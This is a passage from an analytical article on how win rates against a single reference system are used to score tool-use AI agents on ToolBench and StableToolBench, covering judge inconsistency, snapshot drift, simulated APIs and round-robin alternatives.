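Kumar and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to report "improvements" of 22.54% and 16.14% over GPT-4 with ReAct and with DFSDT. Both figures are differences between win rates over GPT-3.5 with ReAct. The first should be 22.14, because their table lists GPT-4 with ReAct at 64.0% when the correct figure is 64.4%. They had already run direct comparisons, which are a better way to answer the question.

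The same results can be read with TOPGUN, a very strong system, as the reference and its seven opponents as the candidates. Against TOPGUN, ToolLLaMA with ReAct scores 15.4% and GPT-4 with DFSDT scores 24.8%, a gap of 9.4 points. The gap between the same two agents is 23.4 points when the reference is GPT-3.5 with ReAct.

This compression may seem to contradict the earlier pass-rate formula, W = 1/2 + (p − q)/2. Under that formula, a stronger reference system lowers all scores equally, and the gap between two candidates is always half the difference in their pass rates. For ToolLLaMA with ReAct and GPT-4 with DFSDT, the predicted gap is 21 points against any reference system. This is close to the actual gap when the reference is GPT-3.5 with ReAct, but far too high when it is TOPGUN.

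The formula fails here because it splits wins evenly when both agents pass or both fail, which caps any score against GPT-3.5 with ReAct at 79.9%. To reach 86.5%, TOPGUN must have won at least two thirds of those comparisons, assuming the reference system's pass rate had not changed since the original test. The formula works for agents of roughly similar quality, but not when the judge consistently prefers one agent's solutions.

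### Do stronger references give lower scores?

TOPGUN generally scored lower against stronger reference systems. Its two highest scores came against the two weakest systems and its lowest came against the strongest, but the scores in between did not consistently follow this pattern. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of reference systems, TOPGUN scored lower against the one with the higher win rate over GPT-3.5 with ReAct.

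The most obvious exception is GPT-4 with ReAct. Its win rate over GPT-3.5 with ReAct is almost the same as that of GPT-3.5 with DFSDT, but TOPGUN beat it more often (81.1%) than it beat GPT-3.5 with DFSDT (78.7%). One explanation is that GPT-4 with ReAct failed more tasks than GPT-3.5 with DFSDT (43% against 35%) but made up for this against GPT-3.5 with ReAct by winning more of the comparisons that the judge decided. That advantage probably helped less against TOPGUN, which also ran on GPT-4. If the reference systems are ordered by pass rate instead, 18 of the 21 pairs fit the expected pattern.

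A low pass rate cannot fully explain the I3 results. GPT-4 with ReAct passed 47% of these tasks, GPT-3.5 with ReAct passed only 22%, and GPT-4 won 78.0% of their comparisons. GPT-4 should therefore have been a much harder opponent for TOPGUN, which scored 90.1% against GPT-3.5. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that TOPGUN would score 72% against GPT-4, but it scored 93.7%. Although I3 has only 100 tasks, sampling error alone seems unlikely to account for a 22-point difference. Perhaps TOPGUN did well on the tasks that GPT-4 failed. A single strength number for each agent cannot represent that kind of match-up, and it can hide cycles in which three agents each beat one of the others.

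### Later papers with one reference

Later work has largely kept to a single reference system. *Divide-Then-Aggregate* (2025), which trains a model to call several tools in parallel, defines its solvable win rate against GPT-3.5 with ReAct. Zhe and colleagues used the same baseline a year later. *ToolOmni* (2026), whose agent searches for its own tools, uses GPT-5 Mini as the judge and also compares each answer with one from a single baseline.

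How much a single reference compresses scores depends on the candidate. The systems that Zhe and colleagues tested, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 34.5% and 55.1% against GPT-3.5 with ReAct. In that range, a small gain in strength adds at least 90% as many points as it would at a score of 50%, so the 2023 reference system is still a close match for small models. The same gain adds 82% as many points at 71.3%, which GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct scored on StableToolBench, and 47% as many at TOPGUN's 86.5%. For an agent that won 95% of its comparisons, it would add only 19% as many, so a one-point gain would reflect about as much improvement as a five-point gain against an evenly matched opponent.

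## Can win rates from different papers be compared?

Win rates from different papers usually can't be compared, because papers that report a win rate on ToolBench often use different opponents, judges, tasks and APIs. ToolLLaMA, the model that Qin and colleagues trained, looks better than its baseline in some papers and slightly or much worse in others. When it uses tree search and is compared with GPT-3.5 using ReAct, its win rate is 60.0% in the original ToolBench results, 47.7% on StableToolBench and 55.1% in RETO's tests. A fourth paper compares it with GPT-4o mini instead and reports an average win rate of 25.7%.

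### What "win rate" has meant

Three more papers use ToolBench tasks. *Tool-Planner* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scaffold that groups APIs with similar functions, so that the agent can try a substitute when a call fails. *ToolPlanner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an unrelated paper with almost the same name, trains a small model to plan its calls in advance and use the tools the user asks for. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to pick tools by generating short codes, which related tools partly share.

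| Paper | Reference system | Snapshot of the reference | Judge | Tasks | Credit for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with ReAct | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | 1,100 | Half a win |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with ReAct | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 765 solvable tasks | Apparently no ties |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with ReAct | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | "LLMs" | 600 | None |
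| Wu and colleagues | ToolBench's reference answers | Does not apply | ChatGPT | 100 I3 tasks | None |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, which has to find its own tools | No date given | Not named in the main text | 765 solvable tasks | Apparently no ties |
| *ToolGate* | Qwen3-235B with ReAct | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | "LLMs judges" | I1, I2 and I3 tasks | None |
| Zhe and colleagues (RETO) | GPT-3.5 with ReAct | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | GPT-4o | 765 solvable tasks | Half a win |

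No two rows agree in every column, and *ToolOmni* adds yet another judge, GPT-5 Mini.

Qin and colleagues call their reference ChatGPT and give the undated name gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. The table's 0613 snapshot comes from Guo and colleagues, who followed ToolBench's configuration when they repeated the test. The entries for tasks and ties in the *ToolWeaver* row follow from its scores, which all correspond to whole numbers of wins in StableToolBench's task groups. Liu and colleagues count a tie as no win, but they report scores such as 63.3% for groups of 100 tasks, which is not a whole number of wins. They may have averaged several verdicts, or given ties partial credit after all.

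Scores with different references can even end up in the same table. Wu and colleagues list their model's 75% next to 50.8% for ToolLLaMA v2 with tree search, a gap of 24 points. But they copied the second figure from StableToolBench, which used GPT-3.5 with ReAct as the reference, GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 61 tasks in the I3 group. Their own figure comes from 100 tasks, with ToolBench's answers as the reference and ChatGPT as the judge. They also tested two versions of ToolLLaMA under these conditions, and both scored 69%, so the like-for-like gap is 6 points.

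### How ToolLLaMA fell below the baseline

Qin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues tested the same version of ToolLLaMA with the same scaffold against the same named reference. Yet its win rate dropped from 60.0% to 47.7%. Several things changed between the two tests:

- GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge, for both the pass verdicts and the comparisons.
- The task set shrank from 1,100 to 765.
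- Stored and simulated API responses replaced many of the live ones.
- Both agents attempted the tasks again.
- Ties apparently disappeared from the scoring.

The pass rates account for nearly all of the drop in win rate. In the original test, ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of tasks and the reference system passed 40.2%. On StableToolBench, both averaged 46.6%. The earlier formula, which adds half the difference in pass rates to 50%, predicts win rates of 63.3% and 50.0%, a drop of 13.3 points. The actual drop was 12.3 points. ToolLLaMA did slightly worse than the reference system in the side-by-side comparisons both times, but in the original test its large lead in passed tasks more than made up for this.

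Removing the unsolvable tasks can hardly explain the loss of that lead. Counting each tie as half a win, ToolLLaMA had about 652 wins on the original 1,100 tasks and 358 on the remaining 765. If nothing else had changed, the other 294 wins would have to come from the 335 removed tasks, a win rate of 88%. In one group of single-tool tasks, ToolLLaMA would have needed to win all 37 removed tasks. How ties were counted cannot explain the reversal either, since ToolLLaMA won 55.2% of the original comparisons outright.

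Before building StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues reran four agents on 200 single-tool tasks with ToolBench's original settings. ToolLLaMA's pass rate with tree search dropped from 57.0% to 34.0%, while the reference system's dropped from 41.5% to 35.2%. (Their table also lists the second drop as 32.5%, which would make the new score 28%, but 35.2% fits their other runs better.) So ToolLLaMA had already lost its lead on these tasks before StableToolBench introduced a new judge, a smaller task set and simulated APIs.

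Broken APIs probably don't fully explain ToolLLaMA's drop, because they should have hurt other agents too, and GPT-3.5 with DFSDT barely changed in the same repeat, from 54.5% to 53.2%. Something specific to ToolLLaMA or the way it was run seems to have contributed. Guo and colleagues later fixed problems in the code that ran it, but its corrected group scores still average below 50%. The published results do not establish what caused the drop.

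Two years later, Zhe and colleagues again found that the two agents had nearly the same pass rate, but ToolLLaMA's win rate was back above 50%. When pass rates are this close, the win rate depends mostly on which solutions the judge prefers. Zhe and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo. A different run of ToolLLaMA may also have contributed to the change.

### Tool-Planner in two papers

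*ToolGate* tests Tool-Planner as one of its scaffolds and shares five authors with the Tool-Planner paper, so scores from the two papers should be among the easier ones to compare. The next table shows Tool-Planner's scores with the strongest OpenAI model in each paper. The I1 and I2 scores for GPT-4 are averages over the task groups that Liu and colleagues report.

| Tasks | Pass rate with GPT-4, *Tool-Planner* (%) | Pass rate with GPT-5.2, *ToolGate* (%) | Win rate with GPT-4, *Tool-Planner* (%) | Win rate with GPT-5.2, *ToolGate* (%) |
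|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 73.2 | 75.5 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| I2 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| I3 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 85.0 |

Tool-Planner's I3 win rate was lower with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4, partly because the reference was stronger. Qwen3-235B with ReAct passed 46.0% of I3 tasks in *ToolGate*, whereas GPT-3.5 with ReAct passed 21.0% in the earlier paper. But Tool-Planner's own pass rate on I3 also fell, and pass rates don't depend on the reference. Something besides the model and the reference must therefore have changed, such as the judge, the APIs or the implementation of Tool-Planner. On I2, the win rate rose by 5 points even though the reference was presumably stronger there too.

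The Bradley-Terry formula could roughly convert win rates between the two papers if either had compared Qwen3-235B with GPT-3.5, both using ReAct. An agent in both tables would also help, but the papers have no model in common. The scores for Tool-Planner therefore cannot be put on one scale.

### GPT-3.5 with ReAct is not one fixed opponent

The papers in the first table use two snapshots of GPT-3.5 as the reference, 0613 and 0125. OpenAI shut down the 0613 snapshot in September 2024, so researchers can no longer run the original reference system through OpenAI's API. Zhe and colleagues name this snapshot in a 2026 paper, so they presumably reused stored solutions.

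A newer snapshot is not an exact replacement for an older one. Guo and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 with the 0613 snapshot, using ReAct for both. The newer snapshot won 51.2% of comparisons on average, so the two seem about equally strong overall, but it scored 44.9% on one group of single-tool tasks and 62.3% on the I3 tasks. With DFSDT, the newer snapshot scored 59.8% against the same reference and the older one 64.7%. If researchers changed snapshots without reporting it, their average might hardly change while their results for particular task types changed a lot.

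The same snapshot also produces different solutions each time it runs. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times with ReAct and three times with DFSDT, and used the first ReAct run as the reference. The other two ReAct runs had win rates of 46.5% and 53.0% against it. The DFSDT runs had win rates of 54.0%, 48.0% and 56.0%, so one DFSDT run lost to the baseline. Researchers who rerun the reference system instead of reusing the stored solutions are therefore comparing against a slightly different baseline, even if they copy every setting.

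The judge model can also change while its name stays the same. Guo and colleagues report two sets of results in one paper and call the judge "GPT-4 Turbo" in both. In February 2024, they used the preview version current at the time as the judge and found a solvable pass rate of 73.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT. In their main results from May, with the April snapshot as the judge, the same agent scored 60.6%. The reference system's score fell much less, from 49.1% to 46.6%, so the agent's lead shrank from 24 points to 14. The new judge is the most obvious cause, though the agents' solutions may also have differed.

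A newer reference model isn't always harder to beat. GPT-4o mini came out a year after the original GPT-3.5 reference, but Fang and colleagues make it search for its tools, while StableToolBench supplies them. GPT-4o mini had a solvable pass rate of only 24.9% on I3 tasks when it had to search, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 with ReAct when it received the tools. This low pass rate probably explains why ToolWeaver has its highest win rate (59.0%) on I3 tasks, which are supposed to be the hardest.

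### Old answers and changing APIs

The services behind ToolBench have also changed since 2023, though Guo and colleagues' 44.4% success rate somewhat overstates the decay. They tested all 16,464 APIs with calls written by GPT-4 Turbo, and 9,153 failed. Of those failures, 4,247 were parsing errors. They trace these to mistakes in processing their local copies of the API documentation, which they have since fixed. The other 4,906 failures, about 30% of all the APIs, include services that could not be reached, no longer existed, required different inputs or refused access. Some of these failures may also reflect badly written calls.

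Even at 30%, the decay is a problem for stored reference solutions. For the user who wants a birthday surprise for a fan of Hailee Steinfeld, the reference system might have searched a shopping API for masks in 2023, got a server error and ended with an apology. A candidate that sends the same request to a simulated API today may get a list of masks and recommend one. The judge will then prefer the candidate, although both agents sent the same request. Conversely, if the reference system found a mask in 2023 and the shop has since closed its API to the public, the candidate will lose for a reason unrelated to its abilities.

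StableToolBench reduces this problem by storing API responses. When an agent makes a call, the program first looks for an earlier call to the same API with the same inputs. If it finds none, it tries the live API. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo generates a plausible response from the documentation and up to five real examples, and the program stores it. For a question about today's weather, Guo and colleagues require only a reasonable temperature, even if it isn't the actual one. A human evaluator considered 90% of 50 simulated responses reasonable.

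The system keeps scores stable when services fail. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, the solvable pass rate of GPT-3.5 with ReAct stayed at about 49%. But the system doesn't give every agent the same environment. With the final version of the store, 96.7% of calls from GPT-3.5 with ReAct had a stored response, compared with 77.8% for GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT and 75.8% for the 1106 snapshot of GPT-3.5 with DFSDT. The remaining calls went to live or simulated APIs. New scaffolds that make unusual calls probably depend on the simulator even more.

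The choice of simulator can change the results a little. When Guo and colleagues tried two snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, each at two randomness settings, the solvable pass rate of GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT ranged from 73.2% to 77.3%. They consider this within the normal variation of the judge. But the range is about as large as many of the differences between agents, so papers should at least report which simulator and which version of the stored responses they used.

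### What a single table can support

Within one paper's table, the candidates usually face the same reference solutions, judge and tasks, so a strict judge or a weak reference affects all of them, though not always equally. Fang and colleagues, for example, report average win rates over six task groups of 43.7% for ToolWeaver and 25.7% for ToolLLaMA, with ToolWeaver ahead in every group. These results support the conclusion that ToolWeaver did better against GPT-4o mini than ToolLLaMA did when all three had to choose their own tools. The StableToolBench paper, which uses the same 765 tasks, reports 47.7% for ToolLLaMA, so a reader who compared that figure with ToolWeaver's 43.7% would reverse the ranking.

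When two papers have tested some of the same agents, those agents' scores can be used as a rough check on whether the papers are comparable. GPT-3.5 with DFSDT scored 64.3% against GPT-3.5 with ReAct in the original test, 62.1% in the test by Liu and colleagues and 64.7% on StableToolBench. The judges, tasks and snapshots differed, so the similar scores give some support to the claim that DFSDT beats ReAct with GPT-3.5. The other scores still can't be treated as interchangeable, because ToolLLaMA scored 12 points lower on StableToolBench than in the original test.

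Two scaffolds may even rank in a different order from one paper to another. Liu and colleagues compared Tool-Planner with ToolChain*, a scaffold that uses the A* algorithm to search for a good sequence of calls. Tool-Planner had the higher win rate in all six ToolBench groups, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They argued that ToolChain* works well with 10 to 100 tools but poorly with thousands. In *ToolGate*, ToolChain* has the higher win rate on all three task types with all four models. The newer models may handle large collections of tools better, or the researchers may have implemented one of the scaffolds differently. A developer choosing between the two would need to test them with the model and tools that the finished agent will use.

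## Can win rates against one reference rank the candidates among themselves?

If one agent scores 64% against GPT-3.5 with ReAct and another scores 60%, most readers will conclude that the first agent is better, although nobody has compared the two directly. This conclusion assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent across different pairs of agents. The simplest form of this assumption is transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

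### How a reference can reverse a ranking

Suppose three agents attempt three tasks, and the judge orders their solutions as follows:

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a birthday gift | A | B | C |
| Plan a weekend trip | B | C | A |
| Summarize football news | C | A | B |

A beats B on the gift and the news, B beats C on the gift and the trip, and C beats A on the trip and the news. Each agent therefore wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two thirds with the other. If one of them serves as the reference system, the other two get these scores:

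| Reference system | Win rates of the candidates | Direct result |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 66.7%, B 33.3% | B beats C |
| B | A 66.7%, C 33.3% | C beats A |
| C | B 66.7%, A 33.3% | A beats B |

Whichever of the three agents is the reference, win rates against it rank the other two in the wrong order. B's developers could pick C as the reference and publish a table in which B scores twice as high as A, even though A beats B directly.

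Here the judge had a consistent order on each task, and the cycle appears only in the totals. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the same example with three raters instead of three tasks. A judge can also contradict itself on a single task by preferring A's solution to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's.

ToolBench's scoring rules make both kinds of cycle less likely. An agent that passes a task automatically beats one that fails it, and these automatic wins cannot form a cycle on their own. A's rate of automatic wins against B minus its rate of automatic losses equals the difference in their pass rates, and the three differences around a cycle add up to zero. A cycle therefore has to come from the pairs that the judge compares directly, in which both agents passed or both failed. On a single task, a cycle can occur only if all three agents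 passed or all three failed. The rules therefore give some protection when pass rates are far apart, but little when they are close.

### When every candidate beats the reference

Even without cycles, a single reference may not be enough to rank two candidates. If A wins 55% of its comparisons with the reference and B wins 45%, then A beats the reference and the reference beats B, so transitivity implies that A beats B. But if they win 70% and 60%, both beat the reference, and transitivity doesn't determine which is better. Ranking them requires the further assumption that the better of two agents also does better against any third. This holds in the Bradley-Terry model but may not hold for a judge's preferences. A could win 55% of its direct comparisons with B and still have a lower win rate than B against GPT-3.5 with ReAct.

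In the main ToolBench results of 2023, five of the ten candidates listed earlier scored above 50% and five scored below. Transitivity alone therefore orders 25 of the 45 pairs, those with one candidate from each group. If all ten had beaten the reference, transitivity would not have ordered any of the pairs.

### How often judges are inconsistent

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured these problems on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judges were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same model families as the judges in StableToolBench and the original ToolBench. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each answer being better. An average above 0.525 counted as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss and anything between as a tie.

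Three models produce three such results on each prompt, which makes 27 possible combinations. Thirteen of them fit a ranking of the three models, if models can share a place. The other 14 do not, and Xu and colleagues counted how often these occurred. Two of the 14 are full cycles. The other 12 each include at least one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

The next table shows the share of inconsistent prompts for four trios of models. In the "no tie band" columns, any average above 0.5 counts as a win, so nearly all the prompts that remain inconsistent are full cycles.

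| Trio | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie band (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie band (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (all far apart) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.4 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

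With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, inconsistency was most common among models of similar strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on about a fifth of prompts whichever models it compared, mostly because of ties. It tended to choose an answer by its position in the prompt, so judging a pair in both orders often produced a tie. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons.

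Position also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistency. In the closest trio, its preferences stayed the same in both orders on 217 prompts, and only one of those was inconsistent, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's criteria are also inconsistent in themselves, but for this trio and the standard instructions, a single prompt is weak evidence. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first made it less sensitive to position, but the number of inconsistent prompts rose from 68 to 153.

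Adding up the results over all prompts removed the cycles. None of the 1,140 possible trios among the 20 models formed one. A cycle did appear when one judgment picked at random replaced the average of four: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B.

The sizes of the wins were still not quite consistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their direct comparisons evenly, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. Inconsistencies like this can make a ranking depend on the reference even when there is no cycle. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn and got 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all of them, and on average two rankings gave 61% of the models the same place.

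### What comparing every pair gained

Xu and colleagues therefore propose dropping the single reference. They compare every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results. To test this, they used Spearman's and Kendall's correlations to measure how well each ranking of the 20 models matched the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. Spearman's compares the models' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's is the number of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

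With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so it is easy to convert Kendall's correlation into a number of disagreements:

| Method | Spearman (%) | Kendall (%) | Pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 81.4 | 63.2 | 35 |
| All pairs | 85.4 | 68.4 | 30 |
| One reference, corrected for length | 95.0 | 82.1 | 17 |
| All pairs, corrected for length | 96.4 | 86.3 | 13 |

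Comparing every model with every other in a round-robin corrected the order of four or five of the 190 pairs. The length correction, which removes the advantage that judges give to longer answers, corrected 17 or 18. Without it, both the round-robin and the single-reference method ranked Yi Large first, while Chatbot Arena ranked it sixth. A judge that favors long answers favors them against every opponent, so adding opponents does not remove the bias. The evidence modestly favors the round-robin, given that it requires 190 pairings of models instead of 19.

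### The Swim tournament

To reduce this cost, Xu and colleagues designed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or Swim. It adds models to a ranking one at a time and mostly compares each newcomer with models of similar strength. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start the ranking with one randomly chosen model.
2. Pick a new model at random and compare it on all prompts with a random model from the ranking.
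3. Use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the newcomer's strength from the results so far.
4. Compare the newcomer with the ranked model closest to it in estimated strength, leaving out opponents it has already met. Update the estimates and repeat until the newcomer has had its full number of opponents. For a ranking of s models, that number is the base-2 logarithm of s, rounded up, with a minimum of one.
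5. Add the newcomer to the ranking and return to step 2.

Suppose the ranking already contains eight agents, so a ninth needs three opponents. It first meets the sixth-ranked agent and wins 80% of the comparisons. Its estimated strength is now close to that of the second-ranked agent, which it meets next and narrowly loses to. The new estimate is closest to the third-ranked agent, which becomes its last opponent. The ninth agent's approximate rank is then known after three pairings instead of eight.

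Under these rules, ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings. Xu and colleagues found that Swim matched Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round-robin did, and better than AlpacaEval's single reference did. They made this comparison without the length correction.

Using Swim to rank tool-use agents would require stored solutions from every agent, since any of them could become an opponent. All the solutions would have to come from the same version of the APIs.

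### Twenty-two models as the reference

Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the single-reference design and studied which model should be the reference. They used each of their 22 chat models as the reference in turn, on 500 difficult user questions and 250 creative writing prompts. Five open-weight models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two versions of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. Each judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

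The first test measured how well win rates against each reference reproduced the ranking that the same judge produced by comparing all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a Kendall correlation of 0.957, meaning that 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The strongest model, o3, was the worst reference, at 0.818, or 21 wrong pairs. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was almost as bad, at 0.827. The average over all references was 0.901, or about 11 wrong pairs.

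These figures come from the table that lists every reference, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. For the same judge, the paper's summary table gives 0.983 as the best correlation and 0.844 as the worst. The gap between best and worst is the same in both tables, but the correlations themselves differ. For the comparison with human rankings, the gap differs too, at 0.257 in the full list and 0.191 in the summary.

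The table below shows Kendall correlations with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The single-reference figures come from the full lists, and the all-pairs figures come from the summary.

| Judge | All pairs | Average reference | Best reference | Worst reference (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
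| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

Switching from the worst reference to the best raised the correlation by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when the researchers compared all pairs. So the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge, although researchers usually think far more about the judge.

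The second and third columns weaken the case for comparing all pairs. An average reference matched the human ranking almost as well with less than a tenth of the comparisons, and slightly better for Qwen3 8B. The large drops in agreement came from particular references, above all o3.

The evidence against strong references is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. o3 was the worst reference for all five judges, measured against either the human ranking or the judge's own ranking from all pairs. But Llama 4 Maverick was better than the average reference at reproducing the all-pairs rankings of both GPT-OSS judges. These judges ranked the models in a different order than DeepSeek-V3 did, so Maverick may not have been among the weakest models for them. In a second experiment with AlpacaEval's prompts and 11 older models, the early open model Falcon 40B was by far the worst reference,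 putting 11 of 55 pairs in the wrong order.

### Measuring informative comparisons

Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain this pattern by how often a reference separates the candidates. The informativeness of a reference is the share of informative comparisons among all tasks and all pairs of candidates:

I = (number of cases in which two candidates get different verdicts) / (N × M(M − 1)/2),

where N is the number of tasks and M the number of candidates. Suppose three agents each attempt four tasks, with these verdicts against the reference:

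| Task | A | B | C | Informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Win | Win | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | Win | Win | Loss | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Win | Tie | Loss | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | Loss | Loss | Loss | 0 of 3 |

Five of the 12 cases are informative, so I is 42%. With half credit for ties, the win rates are 75% for A, 62.5% for B and 25% for C. But the difference between A and B comes entirely from task 3. On the other three tasks they got the same verdict, even if one gave a much better solution.

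The informativeness of the 22 chat models as references ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3 Mini when narrow and clear losses counted as different verdicts. If the judge recorded only wins, losses and ties, and its preferences were transitive, even a reference exactly in the middle could reach only about 50%. The more informative references also reproduced the all-pairs ranking better (R² = 0.59).

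Informativeness measures how often two candidates get different verdicts, but a high value does not guarantee a good ranking. A judge that picked wins and losses by tossing a coin would give them different verdicts half the time. The measure is only useful if the judge usually has good reason to prefer one solution.

### Do cycles average out?

Both groups accept that judges are sometimes inconsistent on single prompts. Xu and colleagues consider rankings from a fixed reference unreliable and want to replace them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would also rather avoid a single reference, but they think the inconsistencies largely average out over hundreds of prompts, so a mid-strength reference is good enough for a leaderboard.

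Their results differ less than they seem to, because the two papers measure different things. Xu and colleagues counted how many models kept exactly the same place, which is a strict test. If ten pairs of neighbors swap places in a ranking of 20, every model moves, but only 10 of the 190 pairs change order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted pairs, and an average reference ordered about 95% of them correctly. One reference can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be unreliable for ordering neighbors.

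Using more prompts would help if the inconsistencies come from random errors by the judge, which should cancel out. It would not remove the cycle in the three-task example, because adding gifts, trips and football news in equal numbers would produce the same cycle. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses cycles to detect unreliable judgments, but its mathematical guarantees require that cycles come mainly from random errors, and it acknowledges that real answers can be better in some respects and worse in others. The absence of cycles in Xu and colleagues' totals suggests that random errors and position effects were the larger problem in their data.

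*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher estimate. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of answers belonged to a group connected by inconsistent preferences. But this figure counts answers in larger groups, not inconsistent trios. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one error links all seven in a loop. When Yu and colleagues trained a judge on data with inconsistent preferences removed, the share of answers in such groups fell from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human evaluators rose by only 0.6 points, which suggests that a judge can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

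A paper that proposes a new agent usually needs to show that the agent beats its closest competitor, but a single reference is weakest at separating agents that perform similarly. On StableToolBench, comparing the two directly would take only 765 more pairs of solutions. This would avoid the transitivity problem but could still be inconclusive. Similar agents can be hard to separate even by success rates, which cannot form cycles. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, were too close to call.

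### The evidence from tool-use agents

Both studies used chat prompts, and nobody seems to have repeated either with tool-use agents. The nearest equivalent is an experiment in *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips with tools. The model made eight attempts at each request, a judge ranked them, and the training rewarded the highest-ranked attempts. In one version, the judge compared seven attempts with the eighth, which served as the reference. In another, it compared all 28 pairs.

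The researchers then compared the trained models' solutions with stored solutions from stronger models. The model won 16.4% of these comparisons before this stage of training, 27.8% after training with a single reference, and 32.9% after training on all pairs. It won 32.5% after training with a knockout tournament, which made 14 comparisons per request and used the single reference only to decide the starting positions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain that using a single reference shows how far each attempt is from the reference but makes small differences between the other attempts harder to detect.

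This fits the findings from chat models, but the eight attempts came from one model and were probably more alike than solutions from different agents. *ArenaRL* also did not count cycles, and its own final test was a win rate against a single baseline.

Kumar and colleagues' results allow a rough check. When TOPGUN replaces GPT-3.5 with ReAct as the reference, six of the 21 pairs of rival agents change order. The resulting Kendall correlation is 0.43, much lower than is typical for chat models. But the two sets of scores came from separate tests with live APIs, and several of the agents were almost level. Without direct results for the six pairs, we cannot tell which reference ordered them correctly or whether there are any cycles.

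Some newer agent evaluations don't use a fixed reference. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) has a judge compare the work of every pair of systems in both orders, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. *DSArena* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between data analyses by different models, and adjusts for a preference for one position.

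Some evidence suggests that cycles may be less of a problem for agents than for chat models. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of two coding agents' full records in the judge's prompt, and the average scores hardly changed. This is encouraging because position effects caused most of the inconsistency on AlpacaEval, although opposite effects on different tasks could cancel out in an average. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of bluffing and deduction. However, the rules of the game decided the winners, so this result is not evidence about judges.

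### GPT-3.5 with ReAct among 2026 agents

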